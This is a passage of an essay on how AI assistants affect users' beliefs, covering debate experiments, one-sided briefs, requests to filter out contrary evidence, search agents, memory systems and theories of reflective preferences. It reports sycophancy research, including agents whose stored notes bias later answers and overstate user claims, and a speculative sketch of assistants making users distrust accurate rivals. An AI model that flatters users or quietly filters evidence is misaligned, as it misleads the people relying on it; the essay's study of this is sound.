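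In early experiments, judges answered questions about a text that only the advocates could read. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) found that judges were right 84% of the time after a debate between people and 74% of the time after one person argued for an answer. Single advocates who argued for the wrong answer deceived judges 40% of the time. With AI advocates, there was no detectable difference in accuracy between debate and a single advocate, partly because those AI systems were much worse than people at making a wrong answer convincing. Models now write much better, so this result offers little reassurance.

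In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) found that debate beat the single advocate at every confidence level they examined, and that judges' confidence matched their accuracy better. Human judges reached up to 88% accuracy. However, the debaters could quote from the hidden text. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) review the evidence in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* and find that when debaters have no such advantage, debate doesn't consistently beat letting judges answer on their own.

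Two newer experiments resemble everyday use of AI more closely because the judges already had opinions. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. These judges assessed whether claims about the disease were true, such as a claim that homemade cloth masks block viruses less well than surgical ones. Each judge gave an answer, talked to one or two AI advocates for three rounds, and answered again.

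Carro and colleagues asked people about unfamiliar science and technology, and chose participants so that about half began with a false belief about the general topic, such as that supersonic airliners had never existed. Each person then judged a more specific claim before and after reading the AI's arguments.

| Experiment | Two opposed advocates | One advocate |
|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human advocates | 84% | 74% |
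| Michael and colleagues, AI advocates | 78% | 80% |
| Rahman and colleagues, before and after | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues, before and after | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |

In both newer experiments, people became more accurate after hearing two advocates and slightly less accurate after hearing one. The result from Rahman and colleagues is firmer because it rests on 448 sessions of each kind. In the other experiment, the people who read a debate started below 50% accuracy, so part of their improvement may be a drift back towards 50%. Each group also had only 80 or 90 people, so the gap between the final scores could be due to chance.

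The single advocate's effect on confidence was worse than its effect on accuracy. Rahman and colleagues used the Brier score, the average squared gap between how confident people are and whether they turn out to be right. Lower scores are better, and someone who always said 50% would score 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after a debate. After hearing one advocate, they scored 0.335, which is worse than if they had always said 50%.

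The effect also depended on the judges' existing views. Among judges with mainstream views, accuracy fell from 63.4% to about 56% with one advocate and rose from 64.2% to 71.1% with two. Sceptics became more accurate in both formats, and the difference between the formats was small enough to be due to chance.

Carro and colleagues also had small groups of people discuss what they had read for up to ten minutes. Reading the debate seemed to make these people more accurate, but discussing it did not improve their accuracy further (63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after). Mercier and Sperber's theory might have led one to expect the discussion to help. Perhaps people had little left to tell each other after two AI systems had argued both sides.

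A user also cannot count on another AI to judge the arguments. In the same study, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but most of the other AI judges showed no clear gain, and one small open model's accuracy fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

### When a one-sided brief is useful

The most consistent finding across the models and experiments is the need for an opposing case, which has to reach the person who is deciding. The campaigner's leaflet can contribute to a well-informed vote if her opponents' leaflet reaches the same households. The voter who asks for a brief arguing for rent control and reads nothing else gets no such help, even if there is a lively public debate.

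The audience members also have to know that they are hearing an advocate and that the judging is up to them. People who pick up a campaign leaflet know this, but the man's sister may not, because the six paragraphs he forwarded read like a reference work. Unless he mentioned what he had asked for, she might take them for the assistant's overall view. Knowing that they have to judge still doesn't replace hearing an opposing case. Carro and colleagues also explained the rules to the people who heard only one advocate, and those people became no more accurate.

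Finally, the judge has to be open to both sides. In the COVID-19 experiment, judges who started with a wrong answer and low confidence corrected it after 61.5% of debates, compared with 33.3% for judges who were strongly confident in a wrong answer. Someone who asks to be proved right is likely to be in the second group.

The student's debate meets these conditions well. His opponents will speak, everyone in the room knows that the organisers assigned the sides, and the judges have no stake in rent control. His brief can help the judges decide even if arguing from it makes him too sure of his own side. In cases like his, an AI that writes a one-sided argument contributes to knowledge. But premise 3 is about what happens to the user, and it still holds for the voter and the man with the fluoride theory.

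### Asking for the case against your own view

The landlord, who opposes rent control, seems to be the ideal user of one-sided argument. Her own opinion supplies the opposing case, she knows she asked for only one side, and her request suggests an open mind.

Rahman and colleagues' results on single advocates show how such a request might turn out. The researchers split these results by whether the judge's first answer was right and whether the AI argued for or against it.

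| Judge's first answer | What the AI argued | Judges who were right afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Right | The same answer | 89.6% |
| Wrong | The same answer | 18.9% |
| Right | The opposite answer | 49.3% |
| Wrong | The opposite answer | 74.7% |

When judges were wrong, hearing the case against their answer set about three-quarters of them right. When they were right, it talked about half of them out of it. Whether the exercise helps on average therefore depends on how often people are wrong to begin with. If $p$ is that proportion, it helps when

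$$0.747\,p>0.507\,(1-p)$$

which means that $p$ has to be above about 40%. In the experiment it was 37%, and accuracy fell from 62.8% to 58.7%. On these figures, asking an AI for the case against a belief is a good idea if the belief is little better than a guess, and a bad one if it is fairly reliable.

Correct opposing cases persuaded more of the judges than incorrect ones did, so the judges could tell good cases from bad ones to some extent, as Mercier and Sperber would predict. But the difference is small, so finding an opposing case persuasive should multiply the odds that it is right by only about 1.5 (0.747 divided by 0.507). If the landlord is 90% sure of her view, and her evidence justifies that confidence, being persuaded should lower it to about 86%, whereas many of the judges changed their answer altogether.

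She has advantages that those judges lacked. They were assessing claims that most people know little about, whereas she has argued about rent control for years and can probably spot a weak point faster. She also asked to hear the other side, which they hadn't done. And she doesn't have to give a yes-or-no answer, so she can take one good argument from the brief and keep her overall opinion.

The model's own leanings may affect how good an argument it writes for her. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that AI systems argue more persuasively for positions that match the answers they give when nobody assigns them a side. The judges in that study were AI systems too, so people may respond differently. If people respond the same way, a model that agrees with the landlord will write her a relatively weak case for rent control. The weak case is less likely to mislead her if she and the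 model are right, but if they are both wrong, she needs a strong challenge and may instead take the weak one as a sign that she is right.

The experiments suggest that she should ask for a second brief defending her own view, even though she thinks she knows that side. In the COVID-19 study, judges with mainstream views abandoned a correct answer in 22.9% of sessions with one advocate and in 8.6% of debates. She should also avoid having one brief written in reply to the other, because earlier research has found that judges can favour whichever side speaks second. Carro and colleagues dealt with this by having both debaters write each round at the same time, and she can do much the same by asking for each brief in a separate conversation.

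## Asking AI to leave out contrary evidence

Unlike the landlord, who asked to see the case against her own view, the party loyalist told his assistant to leave anything critical of his party out of his morning news. Avoidance requests like his are harder to correct for than confirmation requests or one-sided briefs. The man with the fluoride theory has six paragraphs that he or his sister can check, and a weak argument in them might make him hesitate. The loyalist has nothing to check, because his summary looks ordinary whatever the assistant removes, and the same instruction will shape tomorrow's summary too.

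### What a missing story tells the reader

Suppose damaging stories about the party appear in 60% of weeks if it is governing badly and in 30% if it is governing well. The loyalist starts out only 50% confident that it is governing well. Damaging stories then appear in five of the next eight weeks.

Someone who reads all the news will end up 86% confident that the party is governing badly. The loyalist sees no damaging stories. If he forgets about the filter, each week without one multiplies his odds that the party is governing well by 0.7/0.4, or 1.75, and after eight weeks he is 99% confident that it is. If he remembers the filter, he stays at 50%, because he would have seen no damaging stories however the party was governing.

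So the careful reader avoids a mistake but learns nothing. A reader can at least learn something from a one-sided brief when it is better or worse than expected. The loyalist could also learn something from his summary if the assistant noted each week whether it had left out a damaging story. In this example, he could then reach the same 86% without reading any criticism.

### Chatbots, news summaries and search agents

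When a user asks a chatbot to leave out contrary evidence, the request can also affect its answers to questions he wasn't thinking about at the time. Suppose the man with the fluoride theory is fed up with sceptics and tells his assistant to stop suggesting other explanations for how he feels. Two months later he asks why he gets out of breath on the stairs. Anaemia can cause both breathlessness and tiredness, but an assistant that follows his instruction closely may not mention it, even though he only wanted to avoid an argument about water.

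With a news summary, the assistant must also decide what counts as criticism. An editorial attacking the loyalist's party clearly does. New figures on hospital waiting times contain no criticism, but they look bad for a party that runs the health service. An assistant that reads the instruction broadly will leave them out, and the loyalist can't see what standard it applied. His news may have been narrow even before he added the filter. *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026) cites an audit that found less variety of outlets in news people get through language models.

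A search agent runs its own searches, opens some of the pages it finds and reports back, and it can lose evidence at any of these steps. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tested ten models on small collections of documents about invented people and events, so that the models couldn't already know the answers. In some runs the user offered a wrong guess and asked the agent to check it. The table compares four of the models on those runs and on runs without a guess.

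| Model | Fall in correct answers | Fall in how often searches turned up contrary evidence | Fall in how often the agent opened it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 points | 55.5 points | 55.0 points |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 points | 9.5 points | 32.5 points |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 points | 0.5 points | 7.0 points |
| Claude Opus 5 | none | none | none |

When the user guessed wrong, GPT-5.6 Luna's searches often missed the contrary evidence. Qwen3-Next usually found it but was much less likely to open it. MiniMax M2.5 opened it almost as often as it did without the wrong guess, but still gave more wrong answers. Opus 5 and two other Claude models showed no detectable effect, so agents can avoid the problem. The search tool may explain part of the problem because it matched keywords, so a query that repeated the user's guess would bring up documents that mentioned that guess.

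Unlike these users, who wanted the agent to check their guess and lost the evidence by accident, someone who makes an avoidance request chooses to lose it. But they still can't tell from the final answer whether the agent found nothing against the belief or never looked. The opposite instruction doesn't reliably help either. When Xiao and Yu told agents to search for evidence against their leading hypothesis, accuracy rose by 30.1 points for one model, GLM-5. It fell by 10.5 points for MiniMax M2.5, even though that model opened contrary evidence more often.

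### How strongly people avoid the other side

Selective exposure is the tendency to choose information that agrees with what one already thinks. *Feeling Validated Versus Being Correct* (Hart, Albarracín and colleagues, 2009) combined 300 measurements of it from several decades of research. In a typical experiment, people stated a view or made a decision and then chose what to read from a list of articles, half of which supported their position. Across the studies, people were almost twice as likely to choose information that supported their position as information that opposed it. The average effect was 0.36 standard deviations, which is moderate.

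The preference was about twice as strong on issues connected to people's values, such as abortion, as on other issues. It was also stronger among people who were unsure of their view than among confident ones, which suggests that some of them were protecting a belief they feared they might have to give up. But it reversed when opposing information was more useful for the task, such as preparing for a debate, though this finding rests on only 11 of the 300 measurements. Albarracín gave the example of house buyers, who will have a house inspected even if they really like it.

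A person with time for only two articles may choose agreeable ones without trying to avoid the others. In *Liberals and conservatives are similarly motivated to avoid exposure*, Frimer, Skitka and Motyl (2017) came closer to measuring avoidance. They offered 202 Americans a choice between entering a $10 prize draw for reading eight statements that opposed their view on same-sex marriage and entering a $7 draw for reading eight that supported it. Of these participants, 63% chose the smaller prize, with almost no difference between supporters and opponents of same-sex marriage. In a repeat with 245 people, 62% chose it.

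Participants gave up only a chance of an extra $3, and they didn't know how likely they were to win. There was also no neutral reading option, so some may have chosen the supportive statements because they liked them, not because they dreaded the opposing ones. But in a later study by Frimer and colleagues, people on both sides expected that hearing from their opponents would be frustrating, take effort and damage the relationship. An AI filter makes avoidance even easier, because a user can write one instruction that applies to every future summary.

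### When not knowing is reasonable

Consciously choosing not to seek or use information, which psychologists call deliberate ignorance, can be sensible. A woman whose father had Huntington's disease, a fatal inherited brain disease, has a one in two chance of having inherited it. She may decline the genetic test because knowing wouldn't change what she does, and a bad result could spoil decades of good health. Good's theorem doesn't show that her choice is wrong, because it assumes that evidence comes without drawbacks such as dread.

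Blind review also withholds evidence, since a famous scientist's paper may well be more likely to be good. The editor removes the authors' names because he expects reviewers to give a famous name too much weight. A recruiter might ask an AI to strip names and photographs from job applications for the same reason. A man whose brother died in a plane crash could ask his AI assistant to leave air accidents out of the news because reading about them hurts.

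None of these people becomes more confident of anything as a result. The woman still thinks her chance is one in two, and the bereaved man doesn't conclude that planes have stopped crashing. So Premise 3 of the objection, which is about people who gain confidence without better grounds, doesn't apply to them. Their filters also work the same way whichever side the information favours. Blind review, for example, hides unknown names as well as famous ones. The loyalist's filter, however, removes only what counts against his party, and he then votes and argues based on what is left.

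If politics upsets him, he could ask the AI to leave out all political news. He would know less, but he would have no reason to grow more confident in his party. If he would reject that option, he probably wants to protect his belief more than his peace of mind.

People can slip from one kind of ignorance into the other. If the woman starts telling her partner that she is in the clear, she has turned an open question into a belief, and the couple may plan a family based on it. They could decide reasonably without the test if they treated the risk as one in two.

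A harder case is a cancer patient who asks an assistant never to mention survival figures. Avoiding the figures spares her distress, but she may have to choose between a gruelling treatment and a gentler one, and the figures are relevant to that choice. It seems reasonable for her to avoid them most of the time, but when she chooses a treatment, she needs either to see them or to have a doctor take them into account.

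### Narrow questions

Many people filter their answers without meaning to. *Confirming Our Biases?* (2026) suggests that the way people word their prompts can lead to selective exposure, possibly without their noticing. In *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, Leung and Urminsky (2025) tested a version of this idea in 21 studies with 9,906 people. For example, someone who suspects that caffeine is unhealthy is somewhat more likely to search for its risks, and a search engine designed for relevance will return pages about those risks.

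People's beliefs only weakly predicted their search terms, but the terms strongly affected what they believed afterwards. In one study, Leung and Urminsky told 346 students to search for either the benefits or the risks of caffeine, then let them choose an energy drink to take home. Of those who searched for benefits, 52% chose a caffeinated drink, compared with 36% of those who searched for risks. Few people search narrowly on purpose. When the researchers asked participants in four studies why they had chosen their search terms, 5% to 11% said they wanted to confirm what they already believed.

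Users weren't good at correcting the problem themselves. A second search didn't make their final beliefs depend any less on their original ones, but thinking beforehand about how the opposite search might have turned out cut the effect of the search term by about half.

The researchers had more success when they broadened the results without telling anyone. In one study, 793 people asked a chatbot how age affects mental ability. Some got the most relevant answer, and others got a balanced one that covered several perspectives. Those who got the balanced answer ended up with a view of older people's abilities that was about 0.6 points more favourable on the rating scale. The two groups found their answers equally useful and relevant. A search engine that secretly showed results from both sides had a similar effect.

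This shift doesn't show that people's beliefs became more accurate, and Leung and Urminsky caution that the effect may not extend to strongly held views. Unlike their participants, the loyalist has asked for a narrow answer, and he would probably notice if criticism of his party appeared in his summary.

A filtered source can also narrow the questions people ask next. Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024), in *Generative Echo Chamber?*, built AI search assistants on GPT-4, now a very old model, and had people research issues such as universal health care. One version used only documents that were neutral or agreed with the user, and was instructed to favour the user's view. Its users scored 43% on a measure of how far their queries leaned towards their existing opinions, compared with 16% for users of a balanced version. They didn't rate their assistant as significantly more biased than the balanced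 group rated theirs. A version that disagreed with users didn't make their queries significantly broader.

### Notes that outlast the conversation

A search engine's slant depends on what the user types each time. Many assistants now also keep notes about their users and use those notes in later conversations. *PersistBench* (2026) uses the term "memory-induced sycophancy" for cases in which a user's stored beliefs bias an answer that should be neutral.

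In *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested sixteen models as personal agents that write their own notes. In one case, a user insisted that throwing belongings away is never right and praised a keep-everything method called Sentimental Archiving. The agent noted this as a preference. In a new conversation, the user asked for a decluttering guide for a client, without mentioning the method, and the agent wrote one that told the client to catalogue every item.

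Across all the tests, later answers relied on the user's earlier claim 68.1% of the time if the agent had saved it and 35.6% of the time if it hadn't. Saving the claim may not explain the whole difference, since an agent that agreed with a claim may have been more likely both to save it and to repeat it. But when the researchers strongly instructed one model not to save such claims, its failure rate fell to the rate in runs without a saved note. Newer models did better. In one of the two agent frameworks, GPT-6-Sol failed about 15% of the time, compared with 71% for GPT-5.5.

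In 38.8% of runs, the note stated the claim with more authority than the user had given it. If an agent does the same with a passing complaint about negative news, it could apply a filter that nobody asked for. The user-directed test has trouble classifying such a filter, because the provider didn't choose it for its own purposes and the user never really chose it either.

AI memory systems can also keep a user's misconception and discard the context that corrected it. *Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) found this tendency in three commercial memory systems, using simulated conversations in which a user expressed a misconception. On moral questions that GPT-5.2 had answered correctly without any history, it switched to the user's wrong answer 5.7% of the time when it could see the whole earlier conversation, and 41.2% of the time when it had notes from the memory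 system Mem0 instead. On questions about science and medicine, which are closer to the fluoride case, the rise was much smaller, from 1.1% to 3.5%.

With Mem0, it made almost no difference whether the assistant in the original conversation had supported the user or pushed back. Having the user admit the mistake helped, cutting the rate of switching on the moral questions from 42.1% to 6.9%.

### A filter that protects itself

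An avoidance request can keep people from discovering, and so from admitting, that they made a mistake. The loyalist presumably set up his filter because he thought most criticism of his party was dishonest. Suppose a newspaper accuses one of the party's ministers of taking bribes, the party calls the story a smear, and a court later convicts her. The conviction is good evidence that he misjudged the critics, which gives him a reason to remove the filter, but the filter hides it because it is bad news about the party. Even if he promised himself to remove the filter if his confidence in the party ever fell below 50%, his summaries are unlikely to bring it that low.

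Epistemic lock-in is the extreme version of this, where people's beliefs become permanently closed to correction. In *A Sketch of AI-Driven Epistemic Lock-In*, Gooen (2025) imagines how it could happen to most of the population. The sketch, which Gooen labels speculative fiction, begins in 2028 and assumes that developers broadly succeed in making AI safe. People on the American right use an assistant called DR-MAGA, and the far left uses DR-JUSTICE. A more accurate assistant exists, but it is slow, expensive and unpleasant to talk to, and DR-MAGA becomes very good at making its own users distrust that assistant. The assistants compete hardest for people who haven't yet committed to one, because they are the easiest to win over. Eventually most people settle on one assistant and leave more and more decisions to it.

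Betting might break the lock-in, because an accurate assistant can win money from inaccurate ones. In Gooen's sketch, this works for a while, and all the assistants come to agree about precise facts that people can soon check. But the less accurate assistants also develop worldviews that are extremely hard to test, or in which the bets they lose don't matter. People therefore make good short-term decisions but still disagree about almost everything else.

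Gooen offers no evidence that any of this will happen, but the distinction between checkable and uncheckable beliefs is plausible. It fits the finding by Hart and colleagues that people look for opposing information when it is useful to them. If the man with the fluoride theory buys a water filter and is still tired three months later, he has a strong reason to look for another cause. The loyalist loses almost nothing by being wrong about his party, since his vote is very unlikely to decide an election. Lock-in is therefore a more serious worry for political beliefs than for beliefs about what is making someone tired.

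The man could also hear contrary evidence from his sister or a doctor, who aren't bound by the instructions he gave his assistant. Another AI might help too. *Answer Bubbles* (2026) compared search systems on 11,000 real queries and found that the same query could produce different sources and summaries depending on the system. But people have to want a second opinion, and *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites earlier research in which people looked for outside confirmation less often when using AI.

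In *DeliberationBench* (2026), 44% of participants who discussed US political issues with a language model said the conversation had changed their views, though the gap between Democrats and Republicans did not shrink. Someone who has told an AI to always leave out contrary evidence might never hear the arguments that changed those participants' minds.

A filter can lock someone in more firmly when more of their information passes through it. The loyalist's filter covers only one summary a day, so he may still hear about the minister's conviction from a colleague. If the same assistant also chose his podcasts, answered his questions and sorted his messages, a one-sentence instruction he typed a year ago could keep the news out of all of them.

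## The reply that AI should serve what users would want on reflection

The loyalist may have typed his instruction in anger after reading one unfair article about his party. If so, an assistant that still obeys it a year later is acting on a mood that has long passed. A defender of the user-directed test can therefore say that what counts is the user's reflective aim, the one he would endorse after calm, informed consideration. On this view, if the loyalist wouldn't endorse the filter, he never set its objective in the relevant sense, and premise 2 of the objection is false.

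This reply works well for the man with the fluoride theory because he already wants to stop being tired, so nobody has to guess what a wiser version of him would want. An assistant that mentioned anaemia would be correcting his mistake about how to achieve that, like a taxi driver telling a passenger with a train to catch that he has named the wrong station.

The loyalist is a harder case, because he may want both to know how well the country is governed and to stay loyal to his party. The defender needs some way to decide which of these wishes the assistant should serve.

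### Wanting to want something

People have desires about their own desires, as when a smoker wants a cigarette and also wants not to want it. In 1971, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt used the term "second-order volition" for the wish that a particular desire be the one that moves you to act. In one of his examples, an unwilling addict acts on his craving for a drug, although he wants not to act on it. Course notes from Pomona College explain that the addict's will is not free because it is not the will he wants to have.

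Someone might crave reassurance in the same way and wish they didn't give in to the craving. An assistant that reassures them on demand would then be a bit like a dealer who claims to respect the addict's choices.

But many users may have no such wish. Frankfurt used the word "wanton" for someone who "does not care about his will" (quoted in Texas A&M University–Corpus Christi's *Frankfurt's Theory*). Few people are like that about everything, but the loyalist may never have asked himself whether he wants to be someone who filters his news. Or he might have a second-order wish that favours the filter. If he admires steadfastness, he may want to be rid of his curiosity about what the other side thinks.

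It isn't obvious why a user's desires about their own desires should override the desires themselves. Joe Carlsmith, in *On the limits of idealized values*, points out that both are just desires, and asks what gives the higher-order ones their authority.

### What a better-informed self would want

Another approach is to ask what the user would want if he knew more. The philosopher Peter Railton developed an influential version. According to Zhuang's *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, Railton holds that something is good for a person if a fully rational and fully informed version of that person would want the actual person to desire it. The definition concerns what the informed version would want for the actual person because the two may have different needs. For example, a man who already knows why he is tired has no use for a blood test, but he would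 want his uninformed self to want one.

In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart and doesn't know that they are incompatible. The marriage would be bad for her. But the philosopher David Enoch asked why informed wishes should count for more if a person's wishes are what make things good for them. Similarly, we have reason to change a watch's battery only because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows.

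Sobel answers that information shows people what they are choosing between. Only a person's own response makes an ice-cream flavour their favourite, but in a careful tasting people still clear their palates between flavours so that they respond to the ice cream and not to their toothpaste. In the same way, no one should treat the loyalist's choice as considered until he knows what life with the filter would be like, including that he might be the last of his friends to hear that a court had convicted the minister.

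But full information may be too demanding a standard. The philosopher Connie Rosati made two objections to it, which Norlin (1995) summarises in a review. The first is that people may not care what their fully informed selves would want. Someone who bluntly lists his friends' faults would feel their discomfort if he were fully informed, but without that empathy he has little reason to be moved by his informed self's advice. The second is that some choices determine what sort of person someone becomes, and a fully informed self who could fully appreciate each of the possible lives might have no personality left on which to base a preference.

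Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, also argued that the approach is unworkable. An adviser who lives the possible lives one after another carries memories of earlier lives into later ones, while one who forgets each life before starting the next may reach conflicting verdicts. The writer Gwern outlines this argument in *Against utilitarianism* and replies that the argument requires an adviser who never errs, a standard that perhaps no way of judging could meet.

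These problems are less serious for someone choosing between a one-sided answer and a full count of the studies, since that choice doesn't require anyone to live two lives. But full information causes a different problem when the request is about a belief. A fully informed version of the man would know whether fluoride was making him tired, so anyone working out what that version would want would have to know it too, and the user-directed test would no longer be neutral.

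The defender should therefore adopt a weaker sense of "informed", in which the user knows how the assistant will choose its evidence, what kind it will leave out, and how such answers tend to affect people. The assistant can explain all this without taking a view on fluoride. Norlin suggests that Rosati might accept a more modest account like this, limited to what a person is capable of knowing.

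### Tools designed for later approval

Forethought's *Design Sketches: Angels-on-the-Shoulder* (2026) describes how a product could serve users' reflective aims. One of its five proposed tools is a feed that recommends what to read and watch. Users would rate items a few days later, after the immediate appeal had faded, and the system would combine these ratings with occasional longer interviews about what they value. Users could also steer the feed directly, for example by saying "I'm looking to be challenged today".

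Another tool would help people reflect by letting them do most of the talking, asking questions and pushing back where something seemed wrong. A "guardian angel" would run in the background and step in when someone was about to do something they might regret. It would look for signs of tiredness or hurry and take account of the user's earlier commitments. Depending on how serious the problem was, it might do nothing, show a small visual cue, ask a gentle question or give an explicit warning. If the man with the fluoride theory were about to forward his six paragraphs to his sister, it might ask whether he had told her what he had asked the AI for.

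Forethought acknowledges that people may struggle to judge, even in hindsight, which content did them good. It also acknowledges that those with the most to gain may have beliefs too fixed for them to start reflecting, and that some users could find a guardian angel paternalistic. People can also make decisions that they endorse but that are bad for the world, Forethought admits, though it thinks things generally go better when people decide well by their own standards. A tool that fully served people's reflective aims could therefore still leave someone with badly supported beliefs, if that was what they endorsed.

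### The dogmatist who says yes

Suppose the assistant explains the filter to the loyalist when he has time to think. It tells him that it has been removing about one story in eight, that readers with such filters tend to become too sure of themselves, and that it can stop whenever he likes. He thinks it over and tells it to continue. He says his party is fighting for the country's future, and a good member doesn't look for reasons to doubt the party.

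Evidence suggests that such people exist. In two studies reported in *People recognize and condone their own morally motivated reasoning*, Cusimano and Lombrozo (2023) asked 347 American adults about propositions such as whether God exists. Participants' judgments of a belief's moral goodness helped predict whether they held it and how justified they felt, even after accounting for the evidence they thought they had. When the researchers prompted people in later studies to reason in morally biased ways, the participants noticed the influence of their moral concerns and still rated their reasoning as ideal.

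This is an exception to Kunda's account, in which people need to think of themselves as objective. It weakens the reply, because telling people about their bias won't change their minds if they approve of it. But Cusimano and Lombrozo did not test what people would say after long reflection or once they saw how the bias had harmed them. The loyalist may also be rare, since Leung and Urminsky found that people seldom search narrowly on purpose. Still, dogmatists are probably overrepresented among people who write avoidance requests.

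If the defender accepts the loyalist's considered approval of the filter, the filter passes the revised test. But the loyalist may still grow more confident every week without better grounds for his beliefs, so the objection still applies to him.

If the defender replies that nobody who had reflected properly would choose the filter, they build a love of open inquiry into the definition of reflection. Carlsmith asks why what we want in a calm state should count for more than what we want in a heated one, and argues that the facts alone can't settle such questions. He also considers people who would endorse locking in their beliefs early and would then stay permanently ignorant. Insisting that they take in all the information first applies a standard they reject.

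The philosopher Benjamin Lang gives a more hopeful answer in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?* (2025), where he considers a user with repugnant values. Lang expects those values to weaken if an AI adviser keeps asking the user to justify them, because bad values tend not to survive self-examination. The loyalist's filter might not survive such questioning either. Lang offers no data for this prediction about people.

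### Who decides what the user really wants

Lang's paper is about AI advisers that learn a user's values and help the user live by them. The adviser would build one model of the user as they are and another of who they hope to become, then give advice meant to narrow the gap. If a host offered a lapsed vegetarian a meat dish, she might ask the adviser what to do, and it would remind her of her hopes. She might then reply that she doesn't hold those values.

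Lang gives three possible explanations. The adviser may have misunderstood her from the start, she may have changed her mind, or she may still hold the values and be denying it because the meat smells good. Lang calls the task of deciding between these the Anchoring Problem. An adviser that "drops anchor" sticks to the values it first recorded and may ignore a real change. One that "chases the horizon" accepts whatever she says now and may indulge every weak moment.

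Lang's solution is "co-reasoning", in which the adviser and the user each give reasons and can challenge the other's. The adviser asks what has changed, and it requires a better explanation for a change that is abrupt, significant and poorly motivated than for a small one with an obvious cause. If it can't tell what happened, it doesn't update its models until it learns more, but it never vetoes the user's decision about dinner.

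This is sensible, but it gives whoever builds the adviser a lot of influence. In *Dropping Anchor in Rough Seas* (2025), the philosopher Matthieu Queloz replied that the user and the adviser are far from equal. The adviser can tell a user that "you felt differently on these 132 prior occasions", and few people could argue with such a record, even when the adviser had drawn the wrong conclusion from it.

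Lang responds in *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors* (2025) that strong evidence should be hard to resist. If thirty friends and relatives all remembered you feeling differently, you would take them seriously. But those people have separate memories and can correct one another. The adviser's 132 occasions all come through one system, which chose what to record and how to describe it, and may have encouraged some of those feelings.

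Lang also argues that a properly personalised adviser would take its information only from the user, so outsiders could influence it only through the background assumptions its designers have to make. These include rules of logic, standards of evidence and a theory of how people's values change. Lang suggests that designers may need to disclose some of them. But the theory of how values change is important, because it determines when the adviser believes a user who says that she has changed.

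The user-directed test runs into the same difficulty. Suppose two people type the loyalist's request, and the assistant obeys one but decides the other doesn't really mean it. If the company has no agenda, it has only made a guess. But if it earns more when users come back, it has a reason to guess that they want agreement, and an auditor will find it hard to tell a convenient guess from an honest one. Under the original test, an auditor could check the assistant's answers against what users had typed, but the revised test replaces their words with the company's theory of them. *The philosophic turn for AI agents* (Koralus, 2025) describes a similar dilemma for people who rely on AI to make decisions. Complex choices may overwhelm them, or someone else may control how the choices are presented.

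There may be no hidden answer for the company to find. In *On the Fundamental Limitations of AI Moral Advisors* (2025), Queloz argues that moral matters are unsystematic, and that this counts against personalised advisers. A machine can't just extend a person's past choices to a new case, because sometimes the person has yet to decide. The loyalist may never have had to choose between his party and the truth. Lang agrees that the decision has to be his, and sees co-reasoning as a way to help him make it.

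### Reflection after months of agreement

The man with the fluoride theory might also reflect calmly in April, after an assistant has been agreeing with him since January. By then he thinks the science is settled and his sister is being stubborn. If someone asks whether he would like more balanced answers, he says no because he doesn't want to hear from people who are wrong. That seems a good reason to him, but he got it from the answers he is endorsing.

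Carlsmith gives a similar example about values, in which an altruist learns that a novel containing no falsehoods would turn her into an egoist who was glad to have read it. Her later gratitude can't show that reading it was an improvement, because she would be just as grateful if the book had corrupted her. As Carlsmith points out, almost any process that changes what people care about can produce people who approve of the process.

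Telling the man about anaemia would influence him, and may well change what he wants to do next. A standard based on what he would have wanted without any influence from the AI would therefore rule out the most useful thing the assistant could say. The defender could instead appeal to what the man would conclude after unlimited time to think, but nobody can work that out, and the answer might depend on what he happened to read first. Making the assistant indifferent to what he ends up believing wouldn't help either. A good teacher cares very much whether the pupil understands, and tries another explanation if the first one fails.

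People's goals are partly unsettled, and any conversation about those goals can change them. This was true long before AI, and if it made reflection worthless, nobody could learn from second thoughts. A practical response is to look for aims that stay the same whatever the person has heard or read along the way. In January the man wanted to stop being tired, he still wants it in April, and he would want it if he had spent those months reading sceptics. But his wish to hear no more about anaemia depends heavily on what the assistant told him. His approval before the assistant can influence him is also better evidence than his approval afterwards, because a successfully brainwashed person would be pleased with the result.

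### Asking, reviewing and instructing in advance

An assistant can reduce the guesswork by asking the man whether he wants help making his case to his sister or wants to know if the case is true. Answering takes him only a few seconds. But he answers in the same mood in which he made the request, and he may say he wants the truth because that answer sounds better. Lang favours combining what people say about themselves with records of what they do, since people can lack self-insight and records are easy to misread.

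Delayed review corrects for a user's passing mood but may do little about false beliefs. Suppose a hundred people ask an assistant to prove them right, fifty of them are wrong, and only five of those fifty find out within a week. If everyone else is still happy, 95 of the hundred will approve of their answers. A system trained on those ratings would treat agreement as what people want even on reflection. Delayed ratings work much better for angry emails, because the reply usually arrives within the week. In the Claude conversations, users likewise often regretted messages they had sent but seldom regretted beliefs they had adopted.

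A better review would show users what they had missed. When the assistant asks for a rating, it could tell the user that it picked five supporting studies out of twenty and left out twelve opposing ones. It could also wait to ask until the user can check a result, such as whether a water filter has made him less tired.

People can also give instructions in advance to bind their later selves. In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens' song, and tells them to ignore him if he begs to be untied. A user can try something similar by giving an AI a one-sentence standing instruction. The Scholarly Kitchen's *When Your AI Knows You Too Well* (2026) recommends several habits to researchers that would work as standing instructions, including asking a question before revealing which answer one prefers, requesting the strongest case against one's own interpretation,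 and asking the AI to play the sceptic in a separate conversation that doesn't carry over the first one's reasoning. It also suggests putting the same question to a personalised account and to a temporary chat.

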